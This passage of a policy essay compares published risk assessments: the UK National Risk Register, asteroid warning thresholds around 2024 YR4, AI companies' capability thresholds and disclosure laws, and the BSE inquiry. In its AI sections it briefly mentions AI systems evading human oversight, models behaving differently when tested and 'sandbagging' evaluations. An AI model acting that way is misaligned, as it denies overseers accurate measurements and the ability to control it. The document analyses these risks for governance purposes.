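If harms with the same score are equally bad, the scale implies a price for a life. At the bottom of band 2, nine deaths score the same as a cost of about £10 million, or £1.1 million per death. At the bottom of band 4, 201 deaths score the same as about £1 billion, or £5 million per death. The price rises because the cost bands grow tenfold at each step and the death bands only fivefold. Officials probably didn't intend this, but the table of example scores contains a value judgement.

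An outsider can find all these faults in an afternoon because the government publishes its scales. The 2017 figure was much harder to check.

### The estimate of 100 deaths

Britain's 2017 register had separate entries for two kinds of human disease. Pandemic influenza could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. An emerging infectious disease, such as SARS or Ebola, could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and more than 200,000 people in Britain died of it. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) cites the projection of "100 fatalities" in its introduction as an early sign of how badly the system had failed.

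The public entry did not include a calculation, but if "several thousand" means 5,000 infections, then 100 deaths is a fatality rate of 2%, which is higher than most estimates for Covid-19. The low death toll evidently came from assuming that the disease would stop after infecting about one person in 13,000, rather than from assuming a mild disease. At the same fatality rate, a disease that infected half the population would have killed about 660,000 people.

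The assumption of containment was reasonable for some diseases. SARS infected only about 8,000 people worldwide before health authorities stopped it, mainly by finding patients and isolating them and their contacts. An epidemiologist who knew that the British estimate depended on containment could have asked how many cases the country could trace. On 18 February 2020 the government's scientific advisers recorded in their minutes that Public Health England could cope with only five new cases a week.

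In the 2025 register, the UK government writes that it had expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. On this view, the estimate of 100 deaths covered only outbreaks that stayed small, while the influenza entry covered the large ones. It is therefore a little unfair to quote the figure as if officials had believed that no new disease could kill more than 100 people.

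Still, neither entry was a good fit for a new virus that spread like influenza but could not be treated like it and might be slowed by quarantine, and no national plan for one followed the 2017 edition. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it included little on mass testing or quarantine. The government's stockpiled antiviral drugs worked against influenza but not coronaviruses.

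There is no well-known public challenge to the figure from before 2020, though if someone wrote to the Cabinet Office about it, we would probably never know. Readers could have questioned the figure without knowing the missing assumption. They could see that the government expected up to 750,000 deaths from a new influenza virus and 100 from any other new virus, and they could have asked why the virus's family made a 7,500-fold difference.

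The episode is good evidence that publishing a conclusion does not guarantee that anyone will correct it, but weaker evidence that publishing the assumptions would have helped. Specialists may have seen only the number and had no assumptions to examine, or hardly any of them may have read the register. In either case, a better estimate would not have been enough. The House of Lords committee points out that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks for a decade, and the country was still unprepared.

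### What the Lords committee found

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, appointed the committee in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. The government also let members read a version of the classified assessment, and they advised ministers on it in private, somewhat like outside reviewers with security clearance.

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2020) had called the classified assessment "scientifically rigorous", but the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee concluded that it was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". The committee found that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks, neglected slow ones and could not deal with disasters that set off other disasters. It also thought that scoring likelihood and impact in this way might mislead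 officials about their priorities. These faults were in the classified assessment itself, so keeping its details secret had not protected ministers from a poor method.

The committee found a "culture of secrecy" in the government and believed fear of criticism was one cause. The secrecy often inconvenienced local councils, emergency services, volunteers and businesses more than the public. These groups struggled to get information they needed for their own plans, as some hospital staff had in Maryland.

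Witnesses distinguished malicious from non-malicious risks, since only an attacker can exploit what the government publishes. The committee accepted that some secrecy was necessary but called for a presumption of publication, under which officials would have to justify leaving anything out. In its 2022 reply, the government accepted that it should share more but kept the assessment itself classified.

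The members knew in hindsight which estimate had failed, but some of their complaints would be valid even if the Covid-19 pandemic had never happened. For example, the scale's top band for deaths has no upper limit.

### What changed in later editions

The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), was more open. It was the first public version based directly on the classified one. The government undertook to leave information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. This is close to the presumption that the committee wanted, and it gives readers a public rule for what can be withheld.

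The pandemic entry improved most. It no longer covers only influenza, and the Cabinet Office gives some of its assumptions: half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. In a population of 67 million, this means that 4% of those who fall ill need hospital treatment and up to 2.5% die. Readers can ask more specific questions about these figures than about the 100 deaths. For example, a doctor could ask why there are nearly two deaths for every three patients who need hospital treatment, and whether the estimate allows for hospitals running out of beds.

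The 2025 edition contained fewer changes, but officials had started updating risks as new evidence arrived instead of revising them all at once. The UK government also brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessment. It aimed the register at emergency planners, businesses and academics, and stated that the edition was "not targeted at the general public". That may be realistic, since few people would read a 200-page register. This choice also means the government does not expect voters to use the register to judge its priorities.

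In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its own assessment for the first time. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives specialists more detail on disease and other health risks than the national register does.

The 2026 register came out a month later, along with a short guide for new readers. The UK government describes its approach as "transparent by default". The new register added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water systems and interference in elections, and removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The removal is a small but encouraging sign that the register can drop risks that have shrunk as well as add new ones.

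The biggest change was in the rating for drinking water. A failure of water infrastructure moved from the lowest of the five rows for impact in 2025 to the highest in 2026. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) names it and a pandemic, which share a cell, as the two most severe risks in the register. The guide attributes the change to "further analysis" that found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected.

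That may well be right, but a risk has gone from the bottom of the scale to the top in about 18 months, and readers of the guide can't tell what the analysis involved, what was wrong with the old score or whether other scores contain the same mistake. The shared cell also doesn't mean that a water failure would kill anything like 840,000 people. A water company might reasonably worry that publishing the details could help an attacker, but the government could still say whether it had changed the scenario, the number of people affected or the length of the failure.

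The guide also calls a 5–25% chance "high", while the 2025 register prints the intelligence agencies' standard term, "highly unlikely", beside the same band. Both labels make sense to the people who use them, since 25% is a high probability for a national disaster but a low one in everyday terms. But a newspaper could accurately report that the government considers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic "high" or that it considers one "highly unlikely", so the percentages are much clearer than the words.

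The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method so that risk owners can consider several scenarios for a risk instead of one, and expects to apply the results from 2027. This could reduce the damage from leaving out unlikely scenarios, if owners can include some truly extreme ones and the scale can distinguish them from ordinary catastrophes.

### Slow risks and artificial intelligence

The register covers "acute" risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. Officials class long-term problems such as climate change as "chronic" risks. They stopped including these after the 2020 edition because they judged that estimating a probability and an impact works badly for problems with no specific start or end date.

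In the 2025 register, the government listed the chronic risks by name but kept its analysis of them classified. That July it published a version of the analysis, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven groups. It is hard to see why the government had classified its analysis of risks such as biodiversity loss and an ageing population.

Splitting the list makes the risks harder to compare, because the chronic risks aren't on the matrix. A reader can roughly compare a flood with a terrorist attack, but can't compare either of them with antimicrobial resistance. Ministers have to divide money between the two lists without a common scale.

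Britain classes artificial intelligence as a chronic risk. The examples in the 2025 register were fairly mild. AI could spread more misinformation or, if Britain handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. In 2026, the UK government noted that AI could make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, and required owners of acute risks to consider how AI might make them worse. None of the new entries it described that year was an accident caused by AI itself.

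By October the government had gone further with the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced work on "loss of control", in which AI systems evade human oversight, and on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments know how to handle.

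An emergency of that kind would be acute by the register's definition. If AI agents disabled hospital computers over a weekend without anyone ordering an attack, the event would be neither a slow erosion of the economy nor an ordinary cyber attack. AI could therefore fall between two categories, as the new coronavirus did. This time, the categories are public and the government has already said it is worried. The next edition will show whether the government gives AI accidents their own entry, with a scenario and a likelihood that others can dispute.

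### Whether money and plans followed

The UK government has done more about pandemics. It published a preparedness strategy in March 2026, backed by about £1 billion of health protection measures, and is setting up a network of biosecurity centres for £1.83 billion. It has also rehearsed its response in a national exercise. In its 2025 action plan, it promised £4.2 billion for flood defences and more than £1 billion for high-containment laboratories.

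The strategy and the money were most likely a response to Covid-19 rather than to the register. Pandemics had been near the top of the government's list for ten years before Covid-19, but the strategy and the money came only afterwards. The pandemic probably also explains the register's greater openness, since ministers had just lived through a disaster and a parliamentary committee was criticising them. The Cabinet Office had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method, and such private advice may have mattered as much as anything the public read.

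We also can't tell from these sums whether the priorities are right. The flood budget is larger than the pandemic budget, although the register gives pandemics a higher impact score. That would be sensible if flood defences were better value, but the matrix doesn't show what an extra pound would achieve. The figures may cover different periods, and the money for laboratories and biosecurity centres may overlap.

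More basically, the government often doesn't know how much it spends on a risk. In December 2023, CIR Magazine's *UK government underprepared for extreme weather events* reported the NAO's finding that the government did not track or evaluate its spending on extreme weather. In 2026, the NAO found a similar problem with severe space weather, the solar storms that can damage power grids and satellites. According to New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO*, the government did not know its total spending on the risk and had not said how resilient it wanted the country to be. Critics can't show that ministers spend too much or too little on a risk if ministers don't know the total and haven't set a target.

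The National Audit Office published a broader report, *Risk management in government*, on 18 November 2026. It found that many departments had strengthened their arrangements, but that most of the progress had been in "tools, frameworks and processes". Departments varied widely in how far they used risk management to make decisions. The report covers ordinary risks such as fraud and late projects as well as national emergencies, and it does not assess whether spending on risk was good value overall. Still, it suggests that a department can have an excellent register without changing how it sets its budget.

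The British government doesn't publish its National Capabilities Assessment, the document that would help critics most. In it, officials compare what the country can do with what the worst-case scenarios would require. In 2026 a red team challenged their assessment of 23 capabilities for the first time. The Cabinet Office writes that it is now dealing with the weaknesses found, but it doesn't list them. There are good reasons to hide gaps in the defences against a chemical attack, but fewer to hide a shortage of hospital beds in a pandemic or of pumps in a flood. After a trial in December 2025, the Cabinet Office also plans to have independent panels examine its preparations for the largest emergencies. They could publish their findings on natural hazards without helping an enemy.

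In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the country underprepared and the government apparently complacent in its report *Are we ready?*. The committee complained that most plans dealt with one emergency at a time, although a power cut can quickly lead to a water shortage and a communications failure. Its predecessors had made nearly the same complaint in 2021. Officials have partly addressed it, and the register now includes eight linked scenarios, but the problem remains after five years of public criticism.

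### New Zealand's secret register

New Zealand's government also kept a national risk register, but in 2021, when Boyd and Wilson were arguing that openness should be the default, the register was secret. New Zealanders could not find out which disasters their government considered most serious or how it had scored them.

The government has since become more open about deliberate threats. In August 2023 it published its first national security strategy, which lists 12 main concerns, including terrorism, foreign interference and cyber security. The intelligence service published a threat assessment the same month and has done so every year since. These documents let people debate the government's assessment of foreign spying. But unlike the British matrix, none of them places earthquakes, pandemics and attacks on a common scale.

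This order of publication is odd, because earthquakes and volcanoes have killed far more New Zealanders than espionage has, and the case for secrecy about them is weakest.

Comparing the two countries gives a rough idea of what a public register achieves. Britain had one before Covid-19 and New Zealand didn't, yet both planned mainly for influenza. New Zealand then did much better, largely because it improvised an early border closure. Its distance from other countries and a few extra weeks to watch the virus spread elsewhere also helped. Secrecy did not contribute to this result, but Britain's openness evidently did not lead anyone to correct the focus on influenza, the same mistake that officials in New Zealand were making in private.

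One comparison between two very different countries supports few firm conclusions. The 2017 British register is also a poor example of openness, because it left out assumptions that specialists would have needed. New Zealand could do better at little cost, starting with the entries for earthquakes, eruptions and disease. Beside each estimate of deaths, it could print how many people officials expect to be affected, what they expect to limit the damage, and how much the government spends on that protection.

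## Published action thresholds for asteroids and advanced AI

A body that publishes an action threshold commits itself to act when a risk reaches it. Britain's risk register, by contrast, scores each risk but doesn't commit anyone to act when a score rises. Space agencies and observatories have agreed on action thresholds for asteroids, and AI companies have written their own for their most capable models. Both sets of thresholds have recently faced real tests.

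### The thresholds for asteroids

In February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. Later that year the UN General Assembly welcomed a plan for two new groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to work out how to deflect an asteroid. The two groups published three thresholds in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

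| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The groups also published their reasons. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* calls the 1% figure "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". The groups set the limit for preparations on the ground as low as 20 metres because of the damage at Chelyabinsk. Anyone can check the reasons against the rules. For example, the 2017 paper sets the threshold for planning a mission at 50 metres, but the explanation beneath it refers to a 100-metre asteroid. The later document corrects this small slip and has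 50 in both places.

These rules are easy to apply, but they would look odd to an official who ranks risks by expected deaths. Suppose a 10-metre asteroid would kill one person on average and a one-kilometre asteroid would kill 10 million. A 1.1% chance of the small one hitting the Earth would mean about 0.01 expected deaths, and IAWN would have to warn the world. A 0.9% chance of the large one hitting would mean 90,000 expected deaths, but IAWN would have no duty to issue a warning. It would surely issue one anyway, so this may not matter much in practice.

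A more serious limitation is that the thresholds apply only to known asteroids. Astronomers know of about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids big enough to damage a city severely, and think another 215,000 have yet to be found, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*. A government could follow every threshold and still spend far too little on searching for undiscovered asteroids.

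### The Torino scale

Astronomers explain the risk of asteroid impacts to the public using the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. The scale combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | Merits attention by astronomers |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat |
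| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) damage |

An asteroid with at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth is rated level 3 on the Torino scale if it could destroy a small area, and level 4 if it could devastate a region. CNEOS, NASA's centre for calculating asteroid orbits, points out that the rating ignores how much time is left. An asteroid due next year could have the same rating as one due in 80 years, though the descriptions of some levels say how soon officials should get involved.

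Richard Binzel, the astronomer who devised the scale, later reworded it. Rayl (2005) reports that the description of levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording made the scale less alarming without changing the calculations or any threshold.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier and would return in December 2032. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide. CNEOS, NEODyS (an Italian group) and a European Space Agency (ESA) centre calculated its orbit separately. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), by a US Air Force colonel on secondment to NASA, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails.

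The first estimates of the chance of a collision were about 0.05%. The three centres agreed to within 20%, but the asteroid was so close to a boundary on the Torino scale that NASA rated it 0 and the two European centres rated it 1. The estimates then climbed for seven weeks. These are NASA's figures:

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
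| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

By 27 January all three centres put the chance of impact above 1%. Two days later IAWN sent its first warning that was not part of an exercise, and on 30 January the UN's space office passed it to all 193 member states. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the probability, the threshold that had triggered the notice, the regions where the asteroid might land and the date by which astronomers would lose sight of it. IAWN also warned that the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

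IAWN therefore kept its promise within days, during a change of government in Washington and after wildfires had closed the laboratory that houses CNEOS. One analyst continued NASA's calculations from his home in Idaho.

However, the 1% threshold was reached too late for some useful work. Radar can measure an asteroid's orbit extremely precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The only suitable radar still working could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, when NASA was just confirming that it belonged at level 1. A larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico might have settled whether it would hit Earth in early January, but that radar had collapsed in 2020. Many of the astronomers who study asteroids' size and composition also missed their best chance to observe it, because they didn't routinely check the list of risky objects. NASA and ESA have since tried out automatic alerts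 at level 1.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

Journalists kept asking why the estimated chance of impact was changing. Astronomers might narrow an asteroid's position on the day of a possible impact to a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies on that line, the chance of a collision is 12,700 in 1,000,000, or about 1.3%.

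New observations then rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the remaining half, the chance of impact doubles to 2.5%, and it doubles again to 5.1% if the Earth is still on the line after the next halving. The chance drops to zero if the observations rule out the Earth's position.

The original estimate of 1.3% was correct whether it later rose or fell. Before the new observations, it was equally likely to rise to 2.5% or fall to zero, and the average of those is 1.3%. Of 100 asteroids that started at 1.3%, about 50 would reach 2.5%, about 25 would reach 5.1% and about one would hit the Earth. A rise in the estimate is therefore no reason to expect further rises.

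The middle of an asteroid's range of possible paths is more likely than the edges, so the chance of impact for 2024 YR4 fell over several days instead of all at once. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well understood pattern. Since January, NASA's analysts had been simulating how the estimate might change, which helped the agency decide what to tell its leaders.

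### SMPAG's decision to wait

By the end of January the asteroid also met the conditions for planning a space mission. The chance of an impact was above 1%, the asteroid was probably more than 50 metres wide, and the possible impact was less than eight years away. But on 5 February SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend any particular mission and planned to look again around the end of April. Borzych describes the thresholds as "recommended guidance and not prescriptive directives".

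The delay was risky because little time was left. Simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggested that a single spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid by crashing into it, but that the small change in its path would need ten years to add up. NASA engineers calculated that a scouting mission launched in December 2025 could reach 2024 YR4 in early 2027, but their leader said that nobody could currently build one that fast. In a meeting summarised by IAWN (2025), SMPAG's chair said that starting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging, though not necessarily too late.

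Suppose waiting three months would have cut the chance of a successful deflection from 60% to 55%. With a 1.3% chance of a collision, the delay would have added about 1 in 1,500 to the chance of a disaster. That is a small increase, but having some engineers compare missions on paper for three months also costs little.

Several teams at NASA and in Japan did begin such studies informally, so the delay probably did less harm than it seems. SMPAG also reasonably expected more observations to settle the question soon, and they did. But if the group's rule was to wait for those observations, it could have published that rule. With a threshold such as "start planning if the chance is above 1% when astronomers are about to lose sight of the asteroid", governments would have known what to expect.

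IAWN's promise to send a warning was much easier to keep than a promise to start planning a mission. Sending a warning costs almost nothing, and anyone can see whether it went out. Planning a mission takes staff and money, and it is less clear what counts as having started.

### How the press and the public reacted

ESA's planetary defence chief said that the agency was "showered with media inquiries", and NASA's posts on X each got hundreds of thousands of views. Griffin's *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, in the *Independent*, noted that by February the press was regularly calling the asteroid a city killer. Borzych concludes that most coverage was accurate and that NASA and ESA's openness was generally a success. But this is NASA's review of its own publicity, and it is better evidence about newspapers than about what ordinary people believed or felt.

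The agencies weren't completely open. NASA thought it misleading to publish a detailed map of where the asteroid might land when it would almost certainly miss, and asked other organisations not to post one. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it with the danger zone wrongly crossing several extra countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake. The orbital data were public, so somebody was bound to make a map, and an official one might have prevented the error.

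Scientists also said little publicly about how hard it would be to stop the asteroid. Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA mission on deflection, told Scientific American that this was "something we didn't really say to the public", because scientists were fairly sure the danger would pass. People in Lagos and Mumbai, which lay under the possible path, might have wanted to know. The experiments on vaccine messages suggest admitting such a problem could have increased trust in the agencies, although it would also have reduced confidence in the defences.

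### A threshold with no rule for the Moon

As the danger to Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon went up. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put it at 1.7% in late February, and by June it was 4.3%. A lunar impact could have endangered satellites and any astronauts on the Moon.

The chance of hitting the Moon was higher than the chance of hitting the Earth had ever been, but the published thresholds don't mention the Moon. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Orbit specialists have since suggested adding them, for example in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

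The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. According to *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact*, it should pass about 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon, with a standard error of 800 km, or more than 21,000 km above the surface. NASA and ESA announced in March that the chance of a lunar impact had dropped to zero.

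### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers calculate that of an asteroid impact, so AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

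OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

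The AI thresholds are much vaguer than the asteroid threshold of a 1% chance of impact. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached it.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out two more gaps. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework did not describe the tests in detail. The first gap soon became important, because on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before.

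That was admirably quick. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have followed its rule, since being unable to rule out Critical capability is not the same as finding it. To check, an outsider would need to know whether work on Astra stopped, what safeguards OpenAI chose and the results of later tests.

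### How companies have changed their thresholds

IAWN and SMPAG's thresholds have hardly changed since 2017, while Anthropic revises its policy far more often. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

Companies have good reasons to revise such a policy, because AI improves quickly and nobody in 2023 could be sure which abilities would matter most by 2026. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document". But a company can also relax a rule just before the rule becomes inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer required protection against some kinds of insider. Eight days later Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time.

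Under Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that reached a threshold needed a fixed set of safeguards, and the company would pause training if it couldn't provide adequate ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers will examine.

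GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. That seems right, but it also means the original promise was less reliable than it appeared in 2023, and people who depended on it could reasonably wonder how far to trust the new ones.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. It says it would first check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change. These clauses reflect the problem that Landemore and Tang describe, in which each company slows down only if it expects the others to. Asteroid tracking doesn't have this problem, because the people who do it don't lose business by issuing warnings.

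A company can also remove a whole category of risk from its framework. OpenAI's first framework had thresholds for persuasion, the highest being a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A more persuasive model will no longer trigger any response under the framework, much as a lunar impact triggered none under the asteroid rules.

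### Laws on what companies must publish

California turned these voluntary policies into a legal duty with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models and reduce the risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. They can withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they left out and why. A company that breaks the law or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

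SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a much higher threshold of thousands of casualties. But the law lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it would face little risk of a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, applies from January 2027. It also requires companies to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state.

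The European Union requires AI companies to disclose more to regulators than to the public. Under its AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act requires a public summary of the data used to train a model, but not a public risk assessment. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and publish summaries only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

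The United States has no comparable federal law. The news site Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
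| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

None of them would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has one threshold for AI help with known biological and chemical weapons, and a higher one for help with new ones that could be far more destructive. The company already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

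Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. This is a serious weakness because AI companies can't predict what their next model will be able to do as well as asteroid analysts can predict changes in risk. In January, the analysts could estimate the chance that the impact probability would pass 1% in February, because they understood the orbit and knew how new observations would affect the estimate. If a model's ability jumped from well below a threshold to well above it during one training run, the company might discover this only when it already had a dangerous model.

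Setting AI thresholds well below the dangerous level would help. If a company can't tell whether its next model will be slightly or much more capable, it needs its safeguards ready while its models are still clearly safe. These precautions would sometimes turn out to be unnecessary, as with most asteroid warnings.

### Who measures and who decides

| | Asteroids | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Observatories and space agencies, by agreement | Each company |
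| Who measures the risk | Three centres, mostly using public data | The company, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who can change the rule | The two groups together | The company, which must explain important changes in California |
| What happens if the response doesn't follow | Criticism | Criticism, and possible fines in some places |

Outsiders can repeat the asteroid calculations. When NASA's estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%, ESA had 2.8% and NEODyS had 2.3%, but the differences didn't matter because all three were well above 1%. Japan's space agency got similar results with its own software, and the non-profit B612 Foundation ran a separate analysis. Micheli (2026) stresses the value of public image archives, where astronomers can look for pictures of an asteroid taken before its discovery. Openness also let in some bad data. Somebody suggested that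 2024 YR4 appeared in an image from 2018, but it would have been much too faint for that telescope to see. Specialists rejected the sighting, which could otherwise have distorted the calculated orbit.

A company's test of a new AI model is much harder to repeat than an observation of an asteroid. Outsiders usually can't use the model before its release, and afterwards its safeguards may hide the ability they want to measure. Companies also have a good reason not to publish their tests for biological weapons, because the tests could contain dangerous details. Unlike an asteroid, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI is working on tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

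The company measuring a model also stands to lose money if the model crosses the threshold, and it can aim to keep the model just below it, whereas an asteroid can't respond to a threshold. This is a strong reason for someone else to check the company's results, although it doesn't mean they are wrong, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra was against its immediate commercial interest. Government testers with security clearance could check the results without publishing anything dangerous, and the SAFE AI Act would place these testers inside the companies. They would be more useful if the companies first defined their thresholds precisely enough for two teams to reach the same answer.

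California can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, while SMPAG could put off its planning without breaking any law. However, a developer can avoid the fine by changing its framework before it has to act, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A waiting period would make this harder. For example, a weaker threshold could apply only to models that a company started training at least six months after announcing the change, so the company couldn't relax the rule for a model it had already built.

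## What inquiries after disasters found about secrecy

Anyone can compare a published threshold with what a company later did, but when officials keep their assessments private, outsiders usually learn what the officials knew only when an inquiry obtains the documents after a disaster. Inquiries can help show whether secrecy led officials to set poor priorities, hid those priorities or merely coincided with them, and whether disclosure would have come early enough to make a difference.

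### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. For years ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

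The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, examined the government's actions up to the day of that announcement. Its terms of reference required it to consider what was known at the time, which gave officials some protection from being judged in hindsight.

Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. Phillips described the aim of the government's publicity as "sedation". The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) says that the government didn't conceal the growing scientific evidence, but never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. An MP quoted in Hansard (2001), the record of parliamentary debates, said that ministers had known of civil servants' concerns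 about human health since February 1988.

Officials thought beef was safe as long as slaughterhouses removed the brain, spinal cord and other risky tissue from cattle, which they had to do from November 1989. Some public reassurances also left out this condition, so people heard that BSE could not infect them at all.

Besides misleading shoppers, this omission probably weakened the precautions themselves. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A worker who believes that a rule is a formality has less reason to follow it carefully. In 1995, government vets making unannounced visits to slaughterhouses found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

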